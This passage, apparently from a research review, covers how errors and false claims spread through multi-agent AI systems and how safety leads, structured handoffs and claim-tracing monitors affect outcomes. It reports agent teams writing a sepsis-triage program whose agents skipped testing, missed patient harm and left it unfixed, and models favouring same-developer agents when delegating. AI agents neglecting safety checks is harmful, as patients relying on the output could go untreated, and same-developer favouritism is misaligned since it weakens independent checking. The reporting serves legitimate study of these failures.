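If each agent responds to errors consistently, measurements of single agents should predict how a whole system will behave. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested this with a method called REPA. They ran the same question through a system twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A separate model then scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs, for four types of error. REPA uses these scores to estimate how much of a change in an agent's input carries over to its output.

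For one type of error in a simple chain, the predicted change in the final output is

y = g(3) × g(2) × g(1) × z,

where z is the size of the original change and each g is an agent's response. If three agents pass on 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 of a change, 36% of it reaches the end. When an error can take several routes, REPA adds up the contributions of all of them. With four types of error, it replaces each number with a table, since a factual error in the input may lead to an irrelevant answer in the output.

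REPA's predictions ranked the conditions by severity roughly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes. A method that predicted the change in the final output directly from the original error, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the direct method. It predicts how much the output changes, not the chance of a wrong answer. All three models came from the Qwen family, and the model that scored the changes was given information about the planted errors and told to ignore it.

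In the same experiments, an error in the input shared by every agent lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points across six kinds of system, depending on the model. An error that only one agent received lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. Access to the source therefore helps only if the source is accurate. If a scanner misread the date on the supplier's notice, giving every agent the scan would spread the mistake.

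### How teams divide the work

How much adding agents helps depends heavily on whether the task divides naturally. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all, with equal computing budgets. The table shows how performance changed relative to a single agent on two of the sets, financial analysis and planning in the game Minecraft.

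| Team | Financial analysis | Minecraft planning | Extra coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents work alone, and a program joins their answers | +57% | −70% | 58% |
| Agents all exchange messages | +75% | −42% | 263% |
| A lead agent directs the others | +81% | −50% | 285% |
| A lead agent, with some direct messages between the others | +73% | −39% | 515% |

Financial analysis suited teams because different agents could examine filings and news at the same time. Making an item in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. The teams still divided it among three agents. One looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting, although only the third agent was necessary. Handling the supplier's notice is more like the Minecraft task. One model could read the notice and draft the instruction, which would remove both handoffs.

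Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that when agents in a team work alone, the team amplifies errors 17.2 times, while having a lead agent limits this to 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced. However, when the researchers divided a team's failure rate by a single agent's, the ratio was about 1.1 to 1.3. If a single agent fails on 40% of tasks, a ratio of 1.1 means that the team fails on 44%.

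A lead agent can limit errors by comparing the other agents' answers, but it can also pass one mistake to all of them. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced one false claim and tracked how many agents came to rely on it. By the end, the claim had reached every agent in teams organised around a central agent, about 98% in teams where all the agents exchanged messages, and 92% in layered chains.

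Their model suggests why repetition matters so much. If an agent hears the claim from n others, and each has an independent chance b of persuading it in one round, the agent adopts the claim with probability

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

In teams where everyone exchanged messages, the best fit for b was only 0.37. At that value, an agent that hears the claim from five others would still adopt it 90% of the time. The fitted rate at which agents abandoned the claim never exceeded 2.5% per round.

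### Checks that nobody makes

Even when a team could catch an error, each agent may leave the checking to another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked both a single agent and a team of nine, all running the same model, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which brings the average to $1,445 even if discharging the others costs only $500 each.

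With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. Because the goals conflict, a lower detection rate reflects a choice to save money as well as a failure to notice harm. But the team's agents were also less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they found it. Each of the eight programmers had one module to write, and a program can be unsafe even when all its modules work.

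Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a fix. This suggests that missing checks explain most of the gap, although a statistical adjustment can't prove it. The model that labelled these behaviours also had access to each program's results, which could have influenced its labels, even though it had to support them with quotations. On a second task, recommending news articles, the link between missing checks and worse results was weaker.

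Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions mentioned safety, and neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system. The researchers had more success when they named one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any file. This worked well with some models but unevenly with two. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with written safety requirements that the manager shared with the whole team. This arrangement brought the sepsis results close to the top of the single agents' range. On the news task, it came within a few points of the single agent for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

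The supplier's chain had the same gap, since none of its models had the job of comparing the instruction with the notice. Adding a named checker takes less work than redesigning the chain, but it makes a team more cautious, which has drawbacks. In the sepsis task, a program that catches more cases also treats more patients who don't have the disease. A checker for the supplier's notice might send every ambiguous date to a person.

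### What gives a correction a chance

Access to the source makes the clearest difference when the missing fact is specific to one document. Yu, Lu and colleagues used their measurements to choose one agent in each system and gave only that agent passages retrieved for the question. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than in systems without the passages, and the systems processed 16% more text. Giving the passages to every agent required processing nearly twice as much text as giving them to one. Accuracy was 2 points higher with one model, higher by a larger margin with another, and 4 points lower with the third.

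A single model with access to retrieved documents can also be more factually accurate than a chain without it. In Jamshidi and colleagues' comparison, such a model scored 0.815 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.769 for the three-agent chain, although the chain had the lower hallucination score. Attaching the original to every handoff takes very little extra processing for a one-page notice. A long contract takes more, and the extra length may reduce accuracy, so a system might pass on only the relevant clause and a reference to its place in the document.

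Structured handoffs preserve details by giving each one its own field. For the supplier's notice, a record could contain the quoted sentence, the number of days, the event that starts the period, the exception, and whether a model inferred any of these. An empty field for the starting event would show the next model that it was unresolved. The best evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, whose agents never lost a blocking condition when they received it directly. Singh and Pawar did not test structured handoffs but call for comparing them with their own checks. Someone has to decide in advance which details matter, as DELEGATE-52 did for each professional field, and even a well-designed record can pass on a wrong date unchanged.

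Exact checks suit such records because a program can compare fields without interpreting prose. The checks need something reliable to compare with, and any error they flag must then be corrected in the text. Since agents often deleted a wrong figure without replacing it, Singh and Pawar suggest inserting the right value directly into the next agent's input. Checking individual messages can also work, without changing how a team communicates. Xie and colleagues added software that traces where each claim in a message came from and intervenes when it finds a problem. The software kept false claims out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

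The evidence for using a different model as the checker is weaker. Chains ending with Llama 3 70B had lower hallucination scores than chains ending with GPT-5.3, but they were less factually accurate, and Llama took an average of 15 seconds per answer, compared with 5 for GPT-5.3. Singh and Pawar tried four other models at the first step, without reference figures, and the models flagged between 51.4% and 87.0% of the false figures. The choice of checker clearly matters, but this doesn't show that the checker has to be a different model from the one that wrote the text. Srinivasan and colleagues improved their teams by changing the agents' responsibilities while every agent ran the same model.

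Models that choose their own checker may not pick one from another developer. In *DecisionBench*, models delegated to others from their own developer 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as chance would predict. Even a checker from another developer shares many of the mistakes of the model that wrote the text, as the panels of judges did. For the supplier's notice, what the checker receives probably matters more than who developed the checker, because a model that receives only the summary has nothing to check 1 April against.
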